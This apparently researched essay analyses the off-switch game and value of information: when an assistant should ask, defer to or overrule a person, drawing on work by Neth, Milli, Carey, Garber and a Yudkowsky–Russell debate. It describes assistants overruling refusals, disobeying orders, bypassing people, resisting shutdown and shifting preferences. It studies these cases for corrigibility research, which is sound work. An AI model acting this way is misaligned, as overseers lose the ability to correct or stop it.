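An assistant that learns from Alice hears her answer and then chooses what to do, whereas one that defers to her does whatever she decides. If Alice never makes a mistake, both assistants act the same way, and the gain from deferring equals the EVPI. But people misspeak, and sometimes they do not know what they want. Neth argues that deferring and learning differ once Alice's answer is a noisy signal, because deferring gives the assistant information but also removes its option to book the hotel after she refuses it. Good's theorem applies only when learning leaves the agent's options unchanged, so it does not cover deferring.

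### How the three options rank

Suppose again that booking has utility U, doing nothing has utility 0, and Alice answers yes or no. The assistant can choose now, defer, or hear her answer and then choose:

value of choosing now = max(E[U], 0)

value of deferring = P(yes) × E[U | yes]

value of hearing, then choosing = P(yes) × max(E[U | yes], 0) + P(no) × max(E[U | no], 0)

Hearing and then choosing is at least as good as choosing now, by Good's theorem. It is also at least as good as deferring, because an assistant that is free to choose can always do what Alice says. Subtracting the second value from the third gives the cost of being bound:

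P(yes) × max(−E[U | yes], 0) + P(no) × max(E[U | no], 0).

Learning from a person's answer and deferring to it have the same value only if the assistant would never want to overrule the answer, whichever one it heard. Deferring can be worth more or less than choosing now. In Russell's example, deferring to Alice was worth 18 and booking at once was worth 10, but with the faulty switch, proposing the booking to her was worth only 6, less than booking at once.

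An assistant therefore never gains, by its own estimate, from binding itself to Alice's decision instead of just listening to her. Given the choice, it would either prefer to listen or be indifferent.

### A wrong answer one time in fifty

Neth's example uses the more confident assistant, whose belief about U is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to an Alice who never errs is worth 40.5. Now suppose her answer is wrong with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. If she would like it (probability 0.9, average utility 45), a mistake loses the booking. If she would not (probability 0.1, average utility −5), a mistake lets it through. So

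value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

This falls below 40 once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Book at once | Defer | Hear, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |

At 2%, the answer has no value because it would not change what the assistant does. A refusal would leave the assistant about 84% sure that Alice would dislike the hotel. But the hotels she dislikes are only slightly bad and the ones she likes are very good, so the expected utility of booking would still be about 2.8. The assistant meets every condition of Good's theorem and is willing to listen to her, but it would book the hotel even if she refused.

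Neth argues that the error rate need not be as high as 2%, which may seem too high for a plain yes or no. Any positive rate is enough if the assistant is confident enough. Neth adds that errors can also occur without a bad line, because Alice might be lying or deceiving herself about what she likes.

Deferring is at least as good as choosing now as long as the person's error rate, e, is no more than the EVPI divided by the average absolute value of U. For this assistant, that limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For the less confident assistant in Russell's example, whose belief about U runs from −40 to 60, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%, so that assistant would defer to an Alice who was wrong 30% of the time.

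When the answer is a bare yes or no, and a yes raises the expected utility of booking, the value of hearing the answer before choosing equals the larger of the values of booking at once and deferring. With a fuller answer, all three values can differ. Suppose, at the 2% error rate, that Alice always sounds hesitant when she refuses by mistake and sounds firm in half of her genuine refusals. An assistant that can hear the difference should cancel after a firm refusal and book after a hesitant one. Doing so is worth about 40.25, compared with 40 for booking at once and 39.68 for deferring.

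### Which mistakes matter

The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that keeps them apart. Let p be the probability that the action is good for the human (U is at least zero), g its average utility if it is good, and h its average utility if it is bad, which is a negative number. The human judges a good action correctly with probability r₁ and a bad one correctly with probability r₂. Then

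value of deferring = p × r₁ × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × h.

(The printed theorem has r₂ where it should have 1 − r₂, but the proof uses the correct term.) Acting at once is worth pg + (1 − p)h, so these five numbers determine what the assistant should do, and its belief no longer has to follow a bell curve.

With Neth's numbers, if Alice approves every hotel, good or bad, deferring is worth 40, the same as booking at once. So when the assistant would otherwise have acted, mistaken approvals can cancel the gain from deferring, but only mistaken refusals can make deferring worse than acting. When the assistant would otherwise have done nothing, only mistaken approvals can make deferring worse than doing nothing.

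The result doesn't cover every pattern of human error, although Wängberg and colleagues present it that way, because multiplying r₁ by g assumes that the human is as likely to refuse a wonderful hotel by mistake as a barely acceptable one. Suppose instead that Alice still wrongly refuses 2% of the good hotels, but only ones worth less than 10 to her. Those mistakes lose about 0.09 instead of 0.81, and deferring is worth about 40.4, so the assistant should defer after all. Neth's 1.2% threshold likewise depends on her mistakes being unrelated to how much is at stake.

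### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had allowed for people who err mostly when little is at stake. In their model the human lets an action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

At U = 0 she is equally likely to allow the action or stop it, and she becomes more reliable as U moves away from zero in either direction. The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. When β is near zero she is rational, and when it is very large she presses the switch at random.

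If the assistant's belief is normal, the gain from deferring is still s² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × P(override).

They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. In the formula, the variance s² is small because the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. The average slope E[π′(U)] is small because the toddler's urge to press the switch has little to do with how well the car is driving. The mean m is large and positive because the trip is worth making, and P(override) is large because the toddler may well press the switch. The gain is therefore negative, and the car should not defer.

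To see how much depends on the car's confidence, suppose the human misjudges U by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20, and let m be 10. A normal error makes the arithmetic easier and gives a curve of much the same shape.

| Assistant's uncertainty (s) | s² × E[π′(U)] | \|m\| × P(override) | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.30 | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 3.09 | −3.02 |

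The human is equally error-prone in both rows. The uncertain assistant should still defer to her, though it gains less than half of the 3.96 it would gain from a perfect judge. It should stop deferring if the standard deviation of her error rises above about 33. The confident assistant thinks there is almost no chance that the action is bad, so she is nearly always mistaken when she stops it.

When m is zero, the second term is also zero, and an assistant should defer to anyone whose judgement is even slightly better than chance. If the average slope is negative, meaning the person tends to stop the better actions, deferring is always worse than not deferring.

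### Disobeying orders

In the off-switch game, the assistant's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses a person's orders to learn what she wants. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot may carry out that action or another. The robot models the reward as a weighted sum of known features and estimates the weights from all the orders so far.

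An obedient robot defers to the human's orders, while a robot that acts on its own estimate of what she wants hears the order and then chooses what to do. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the second robot's expected reward minus the first's, which is the loss from being bound in the ordering above. They prove that this advantage is never negative for the best possible robot, and that this robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is fallible, the robot ends up obeying only the orders that are best for her. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders reveal less about it.

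All of this assumes the robot has the right model of the human. Suppose Alice orders the middle one of three hotels, which is halfway between the other two in both price and distance from the centre. No weighting of price and distance makes the middle hotel strictly the best. A robot whose model includes only those two features will treat her order as a mistake, although she may want that hotel because it has a lift. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they should have, but still did better than robots that obeyed blindly.

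The autonomy advantage can therefore be positive by the robot's own estimate and negative in fact.

Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in a cruder robot, which ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. This robot obeys the first order whenever any set of weights could justify it, so if it would often disobey first orders, it is probably missing a feature. In the simulations, a robot that used ten orders to run this check, and stayed obedient if the check failed, did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The cruder robot also behaves the same way whatever error rate it assumes for the human, while the supposedly optimal robot's behavior depends on that rate. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience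 for now.

### Options the human cannot compare

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also derives the assistant's uncertainty from learning. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. Here the human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses these choices to form a belief about her whole utility function, then implements a new option, keeps the old one, or defers to her.

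One paper objects that Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as someone who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. That is an odd way to describe a person, but it doesn't affect the calculation, since anyone who errs between two options picks the worse one. The paper instead models a human who compares the options with some random error, and its results on when to defer match those of the original game.

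In 1,000 simulations, assistants learned from 30 noisy choices each. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to using an ordinary neural network with no measure of its own uncertainty, and advise against building assistants that way.

Two of their variations drop the assumption that the human can always rank the options. In the first, she cannot tell two options apart if their utilities are too close, so she answers that either will do. Deferring then has two possible results, with a penalty for the imprecise answer. An uncertain assistant will defer less readily if it judges the pair by the worse result than if it judges the pair by the better one.

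In the second variation, Alice has several utilities and no fixed way to trade them off. She might care about both comfort and her carbon footprint, for example, without a settled view of how much of one is worth how much of the other. With a rational human and an uncertain assistant, Benavoli and colleagues prove only that no alternative dominates deferring. This is a much weaker guarantee than in the original game, because booking at once may also be undominated, and the result gives the assistant no reason to prefer deferring. Benavoli and colleagues expect such an assistant to defer more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

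### Trusting someone with every decision

So far the assistant has asked whether to follow Alice on one choice. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask when you should give someone power of attorney over every decision, so that they use their own beliefs to pursue your goals. They prove that you should do so exactly when you totally trust the person. This means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

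E[X | their estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

and likewise with both inequalities reversed. If you learn that they put the quantity above some level, your own estimate should move above that level too.

The link to deferring is clear if X is the hotel's utility and the alternative is certain to be worth t. If Alice judges the hotel to be worth at least t, deferring means booking it, which is no worse than taking the alternative only if the assistant's own estimate, after learning her judgment, is at least t. If she judges it to be worth less than t, deferring means giving it up, which makes sense only if the assistant's updated estimate is at most t. In the off-switch game, t is zero. At an error rate of 2%, Neth's assistant fails the second condition because its estimate after a refusal is 2.8.

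Totally trusting someone is also equivalent to expecting their estimates to be at least as accurate as your own, by every measure of accuracy that rewards honest estimates. Few people deserve total trust on every subject. An assistant might trust Alice about her tastes but not about train times, and Dorst and colleagues define a local version of trust for such cases. They prove the link with accuracy for a single quantity, but part of the link with decisions remains a conjecture in the local version.

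Even under total trust, deferring to a person can be worth less than learning from them. One of their examples can be adapted to a colleague who knows Alice well but is underconfident. The colleague gives a 90% chance that Alice will like the hotel whenever she would, and a 20% chance whenever she would not. An assistant that starts at 50% should trust the colleague with any decision that depends on whether Alice would like it, since the colleague's estimate is always closer to the truth than its own. But suppose booking is worth 1 if Alice likes the hotel and −19 if she does not, so booking is worthwhile only above 95% confidence. The colleague will never book, so deferring is worth 0. An assistant that hears "90%" can infer that Alice is certain to like the hotel, so hearing the colleague's estimate before choosing is worth 0.5.

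### When the answer depends on who decides

The ordering assumes that Alice gives the same answer whether or not it binds the assistant, but economists have studied advisers who don't. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares a principal, such as a head office, that asks a better-informed agent for advice with one that lets the agent decide. The principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest between them is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent with slightly different aims has a reason to slant its advice if the principal will make the decision, and the lost information can hurt the principal more than the agent's biased choices would. Keeping a veto over the agent's decision also usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

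In the off-switch game, Alice knows more than the assistant, so the assistant is in the principal's position with respect to information. They share a reward, so she should have no reason to mislead it, and Benavoli and colleagues show that honest messages are her best choice in their game with imprecise answers. But if Alice has seen her refusals overruled, she might start to exaggerate, and an assistant that expected this would discount her refusals further. The assistant could therefore lose some of the information it meant to use by keeping the right to overrule her.

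### Relying on the prior

Neth accepts that an assistant which overrules an error-prone Alice acts rationally given its own beliefs. If its prior is reasonable, an outside observer should agree. Few people would want a self-driving car to obey a toddler, and Milli and colleagues show that blind obedience to a fallible person gives up value.

The off-switch game was supposed to make the assistant safe without anyone having to write down the right reward function. But if the assistant overrules people whenever its prior makes it confident enough, its designers have to get the prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier. Neth takes an example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that was confident enough in the plan, and thought there was some small chance that people would object by mistake, would go ahead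 without asking.

In the hotel example, wrongly deferring loses much less than wrongly booking at once. Suppose Alice's error rate is 2% and the assistant believes that U lies between −10 and 90. If that belief is right, deferring loses 0.32 compared with booking at once. If the true range for people like Alice is −40 to 60, deferring is worth 17.48 and booking only 10, so the assistant loses 7.48 by trusting its prior. It should defer if it gives even a 5% chance to the second range. An assistant with suitable doubts about its prior would therefore often defer for ordinary Bayesian reasons. But its designers would have to give it those doubts, and a doubt about something missing from the model, like the lift in the middle hotel, is hard to write into a prior.

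Neth considers making the assistant ignore the possibility that people send misleading signals, but doubts that this would work, because an assistant with such a poor model of people would be bad at many other tasks. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Neth's argument succeeds as an objection to a proof that assistants will always defer. The uneven losses still support Milli and colleagues' preference for building obedient assistants as long as nobody has tested the prior, at least where stopping is safe. The off-switch game gives switching off a utility of zero, but switching off a car in the fast lane of a motorway could be far worse.

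## What else can remove the reason to ask or defer?

An assistant can have reason not to consult Alice even if she never makes a mistake. Good's theorem assumes the assistant maximises expected utility and is certain it will reason correctly. The off-switch game also assumes that Alice knows everything the assistant knows, and that nobody else can tell the assistant what she wants. When these assumptions fail, the assistant may stop asking, stop deferring, or both.

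### Extra weight on the worst case

Many people avoid risk in ways that expected utility theory does not allow. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a version of a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a lottery in which one ticket in 100 pays nothing, ten pay $2,000 and the other 89 pay $1,000. But if those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, many people prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences, because the 89 tickets make no difference to how the options compare.

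The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows this pattern. It values an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best,

risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

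If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the worst case matters more.

Suppose the hotel assistant uses r(p) = p². As in the first example, it is 70% sure that the hotel suits Alice, and booking is worth 20 if it does and −30 if it does not. Booking now is worth −30 + 0.7² × 50 = −5.5, so the assistant does nothing. Then a colleague who judges Alice's taste correctly 60% of the time offers a free opinion. A yes would raise the assistant's belief to about 0.78 and make booking worth about 0.2, so the assistant would book. After a no, it would still do nothing. If it listens, it therefore faces a 12% chance of a bad stay, a 46% chance of no booking and a 42% chance of a good stay. The value of listening is

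−30 + 0.88² × 30 + 0.42² × 20 ≈ −3.2,

which is worse than the 0 it gets by refusing to listen. The same arithmetic applies to any colleague whose accuracy is between about 60% and 71%. An assistant that maximised expected utility would find the 60% colleague useless but harmless.

*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) traces the problem to the risk of misleading evidence. In this example, the risk is the 12% chance that the colleague approves a hotel Alice would dislike. Under expected utility, the chance of a helpful answer always makes up for that risk, but putting extra weight on the worst case can make the risk outweigh the benefit.

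Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* defends a version of Good's principle that covers such agents, provided they are certain to follow whichever plan looked best before the evidence arrived. The assistant could plan to do nothing, whatever the colleague says, so listening adds to its choice of plans without removing any. But after a yes, when booking looks slightly better, it would still have to stick to its plan. Campbell-Moore and Salow think this kind of commitment rescues the principle only in a somewhat trivial way. It may be more useful for machines than for people, if designers can build an assistant that keeps to its plans.

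### Vague probabilities and self-doubt

An assistant may not have precise probabilities. Suppose it is 70% sure that the hotel suits Alice, but knows only that a new colleague's accuracy is between 30% and 90%, because the colleague may have the opposite taste to Alice's. One cautious rule is to judge each action by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities that the assistant considers plausible. Without the colleague's opinion, booking is worth 5, so the assistant books. After a yes, the probability that the hotel suits Alice could be anything from 0.50 to 0.95, and after a no, anything from 0.21 to 0.84. The lowest expected utility of booking is negative in both cases, so the assistant would do nothing. It therefore prefers not to hear the opinion.

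In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined how free information can be unwelcome in this way. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for acting on them. They also defend a rule that they think eases the conflict. The example seems to count against the worst-case rule more than against vague probabilities, since the assistant abandons the same booking whichever answer it hears.

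Neth argues that even an assistant that maximises expected utility will, in some situation, prefer not to receive free information if it has any doubt that it will update correctly. A sensible assistant should have some such doubt, because updating exactly by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Take the assistant that was 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. If it has a 2% chance of muddling her answer and doing the opposite of what she wants, listening is slightly worse than booking at once, just as deferring was when she erred 2% of the time. When more depends on the answer, the doubt has to be much larger to make listening worse.

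Evidence can also harm an agent that cannot tell exactly what it has learned. Ye illustrates this with an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions. From a distance, you can only narrow the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, winning 40 cents if you are right and losing 60 if you are wrong. Without looking, you would refuse both bets. But if the hand is at 1, looking leaves 4, 1 and 2 open, so you think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, bet on even and lose. You would lose in the same way at every other position. If you knew which three positions your evidence left open, you could infer that the hand was at the middle one.

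All of these problems can make an ordinary clarifying question unwelcome. Neth presents risk avoidance, imprecise probabilities and self-doubt as reasons an assistant might not defer either, but they do not remove the incentive to defer when Alice knows the utility of the booking and never makes mistakes. Even a very cautious assistant then has no reason to avoid deferring, because it is at least as good as booking at once or switching off, whatever the utility turns out to be.

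Self-doubt can even favour deference, as long as Alice's decision takes effect automatically. In the 2% example, deferring to her is still better than booking at once, so the assistant gains by binding itself to her decision instead of interpreting her answer. Deferring may no longer be better when the person deciding can be wrong. The risk-avoiding assistant, for example, would not defer to the 60% colleague.

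### When each side knows something the other does not

Alice may know exactly what she wants but not what the assistant has found out. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that the assistant may then do better to bypass her, even if she is perfectly rational and she and the assistant share the same reward.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, ask whether to run it, or drop it. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

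| Her computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she decides based only on her own version. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses there, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. Asking now signals to her that the code is for version 2.0.

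The difficulty is that the two can say so little to each other. If the assistant could tell her which version the code was for, she would always choose correctly, giving a payoff of 2, and the assistant could defer every time. If it could instead ask which version she had, the payoff would also be 2, and it would not need her permission. Private knowledge can therefore weaken the case for a bare request for approval while making a clarifying question more useful.

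Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions without any loss. The original off-switch game is a special case, since the human knows everything the assistant knows.

It would be natural to expect an assistant to defer more to a better-informed human, but this is not always so. In a variant of the game, her computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be of type A or type B:

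| Her computer | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. The assistant should then always ask, and she should agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant ran type A code without asking, they would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

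Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the assistant always asks, she agrees on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the payoff is 7/6. On version 1.1 she accepts a possible loss of 2 because the code is just as likely to gain 3. Running type A code without asking therefore adds no new loss, and it gains 1 on version 1.0, where she would have refused in case the code was type B. The best plan is now to run type A code at once and ask only about type B, for a payoff of 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes both players better off, and the assistant asks half as often.

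As long as both players follow the best joint plan, giving either of them more information never lowers their payoff. Garber and colleagues describe this as the two-player counterpart of the theorem that the value of information is never negative. But a real person may not consider why an assistant has asked. If she ignores what its choice to ask reveals, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

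Garber and colleagues argue that even if an assistant bypasses a person only when doing so raises her payoff, this could still be a problem, because the payoff function might not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### When nothing is left to learn

As the assistant learns what people want, its incentive to defer falls towards zero. This is desirable in a dialogue system, which should stop asking questions when the answers would no longer improve its decision. But people also want an off switch in case the assistant's designers have made a mistake, and the assistant becoming more confident does not fix such a mistake.

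Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has developed this into an objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an assistant considers three reward functions equally likely to be right. For each, it can produce an outcome worth 1 if that function is right and 0 if it is not. It also believes that if it were switched off, people would achieve 0.6 by the right function. Guessing has an expected value of only one-third, so the assistant would rather be switched off.

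But the assistant can do better by avoiding being switched off, studying people until it knows which function is right, and then producing the outcome worth 1. This is the same choice as between deferring and hearing before choosing, but over a longer period. A capable assistant can also foresee that it will eventually prefer to act alone, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

Designers might remove the assistant's reason to defer if they make it believe that it cannot learn any more. If it can learn nothing from people's behaviour about the right reward function, it has no reason to think they would act well according to that function if it let them take over. If no possible observation would reduce its uncertainty, it will act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, and it would resist being switched off for the same reasons as an agent with a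 fixed objective.

One argument is that an assistant that truly knows what people want doesn't need correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such an assistant could still lack a fact that a person has, and so choose something she knows would be disastrous. Its uncertainty about the facts should then give it a reason to consult her, even if it is certain about her values.

Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an assistant could become certain of a badly wrong reward function only if its prior had ruled out the right one. Even then, if its function was close enough to secure 99.9% of the achievable value, the assistant would probably do much better for people than they could do unaided. Russell added that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the assistant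 should ask permission for that too unless it is sure that observing is harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that an assistant can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects to gain less from further evidence than it would lose by gathering it, and it can predict that this point will come. In Yudkowsky's view, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the assistant with an average reward function far from human values. If someone found a rule that worked, the assistant would be safe to leave in charge, but it still would not let anyone switch it off or edit the rule.

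As Astral Codex Ten observes, Yudkowsky and Russell seem to disagree mainly about whether an assistant could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about the reward may give an assistant only a temporary reason to accept being switched off. It doesn't prove that the assistant will have bad values once that reason is gone, which depends on the separate claim about learning rules. Russell's 99.9% also depends on a claim about learning. That figure measures error by its effect on outcomes, and a reward function that is right about nearly everything could still lead to a terrible outcome if it leaves out one thing that matters.

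### Confident and wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a worked example of an assistant with a faulty reward function. The assistant chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the human knows. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign:

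| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty assistant calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends. But it calculates that the risky action is better for both values of θ, so learning θ would not change its choice, and the human's orders have no value to it. There is a 5% chance that the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and this case contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The other cases cannot make up for this loss because no outcome is worth more than 2.

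Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty assistant has no reason to obey it. The theorems about the off-switch game and obedient robots don't apply, because they assume that the assistant has the correct posterior over the reward. A wrong prior causes the same problem. If the assistant starts with zero probability that Alice dislikes expensive hotels, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, and the assistant will treat every refusal as a mistake.

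Carey next considers an assistant hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one anyway. This strategy is worth 1 if the assistant works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty assistant can reach its goal by a route where the human can't give the shutdown command, it will take that route.

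Rewarding the assistant for shutting down does not reliably solve this. With a large reward, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the payoff is zero. The designers could instead set the reward equal to what it would expect to get by carrying on. This works if avoiding the shutdown command leaves the assistant slightly worse off, but fails if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

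Milli and colleagues' check for a faulty model can also fail. In this check, the robot obeys at first and tests how well its model explains the human's orders. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, the robot correctly predicts the merged action every time, and the check detects no fault. When the robot starts acting for itself, it performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown commands permanently.

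Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough for programmers to verify and should work even if the prior and the reward function contain serious errors. In a related approach, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the assistant several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that rewards for safe behaviour, including shutdown, always take precedence over the reward for the task. An assistant built this way could accept being switched off even if it were certain about what people want.

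A faulty model can also stop a dialogue system from asking. In the earlier example, the assistant's table understated the loss from an unwanted booking, so it booked when it should have asked. A user can often notice such an error and cancel the booking. Carey's cases are more serious because the error that causes the bad action also makes the assistant ignore the person who tries to stop it.

### Learning from another source

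In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about the reward only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the assistant had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

Suppose that in Russell's example the assistant could learn exactly how much Alice would like this hotel from her old hotel reviews. Reading them before choosing is worth 18, the same as deferring to Alice if she never errs. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth only 15.4, so the assistant does better by relying on the reviews.

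The same reasoning applies to clarifying questions, where it is usually welcome, since few people want an assistant to ask for a date that is already in their calendar. In the original hotel example, asking Alice is worth 9. After a yes from the colleague who is right 80% of the time, that value falls to 2.9, and after a no it falls to 7.4. If interrupting Alice subtracts 6 from the value of asking, the assistant should now ask her only after a no.

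Other information can make a question more valuable. A no from the 60% colleague would bring the assistant's belief close to the threshold for booking and raise the value of asking Alice from 9 to 11.7. But averaged over the possible answers, learning something first cannot raise the EVPI. For clarifying questions, a lower EVPI just means fewer interruptions. With an off switch, the person may also lose the chance to correct a mistake that the other source does not reveal.

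### When asking changes the situation

Good's theorem compares choosing before and after an answer, with everything else held fixed. But asking a question can change what the person wants or how other people behave.

Suppose asking Alice about the expensive hotel makes her dwell on the price, so that a good stay is worth only 6 to her instead of 20. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and the assistant would have done better to book at once for an expected 5. More troublingly, Neth mentions that an assistant may have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. An off switch would not prevent this, because a person whose preferences had shifted would approve of the result. The problem applies equally to clarifying questions and to proposals that wait for approval.

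Information can also harm an agent because others know the agent has it. Suppose Carol owns a painting that is equally likely to be a worthless copy or an original worth $10,000 to her. A collector would value an original at $15,000 and offers $6,000. If neither knows which it is, Carol should sell, since the painting is worth $5,000 to her on average and $7,500 to the collector.

Now suppose the collector knows that Carol has had the painting examined, but she cannot prove the result. At $6,000 she would sell only a copy, so the collector withdraws the offer. No other price works, because she would not sell an original for less than $10,000, and at that price she would sell a copy too. Carol is left with a painting worth $5,000 on average instead of $6,000 in cash. If the examination had been secret, she would have had $8,000 on average, because she could have sold a copy for $6,000 or kept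 an original worth $10,000. She is worse off because of the collector's knowledge that she has the information, not because of the information itself.

This could not happen between Alice and her assistant in an assistance game if both played optimally, because they share a reward. It could happen when the assistant bargains with someone else on her behalf. If a hotel knows that the assistant has asked Alice the most she would pay, it may hold out for a higher price. An assistant that serves two travellers has a related problem. If it asks each how strongly they prefer their own choice of hotel, both have a reason to exaggerate, which makes their answers less useful whether the assistant defers to them or only takes them into account.

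Questions also take up attention. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on feedback placing no burden on the human. That burden may include more than the time each answer takes. If Alice receives so many proposals that she approves them all without reading them, deferring to her is worth no more than acting at once. A clarifying question such as "Which night do you arrive?" is harder to answer without reading it, so this kind of fatigue may reduce its value less than that of a request for approval.

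## How does not knowing what someone meant differ from not knowing what they value?

An assistant faces meaning uncertainty when it does not know which request Alice meant her words to convey, so it might ask, "Which night do you arrive?" Even when her request is clear, the assistant can still face value uncertainty, which means it does not know how good the possible outcomes are for her. To learn this, it might ask how much more she would pay to stay in the centre.

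### One formula for both questions

An assistant can use the same formula to calculate the value of asking what someone meant and of asking what they value, because the formula needs only an unknown state that determines the utility of each action. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, use a single hidden state for everything the user wants, whether that is a particular product or a general taste in flights. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also applies one method to both kinds of uncertainty. The hidden state is the intended reading of an ambiguous question in one of its tests and a person's preferences about household tasks in another.

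Suppose Alice tells her assistant, "Cancel the Friday booking." She has booked both a lunch and a dinner on Friday, and she is equally likely to mean either. Cancelling either one loses a deposit, which she may have forgotten. There is an 80% chance that she would still be glad to have the intended booking cancelled, which is then worth 10. There is a 20% chance that she would mind losing the deposit so much that cancelling is worth −30. Cancelling the wrong booking is worth −20, and doing nothing is worth 0. If what she means and how much she minds are independent, there are four possible states:

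| State | Probability | Cancel lunch | Cancel dinner | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means lunch, accepts the loss | 0.4 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Means lunch, minds the loss | 0.1 | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| Means dinner, accepts the loss | 0.4 | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Means dinner, minds the loss | 0.1 | −20 | −30 | 0 |

A program computes the value of information from the numbers alone, so its result doesn't depend on which rows differ in what the person meant and which differ in what they value.

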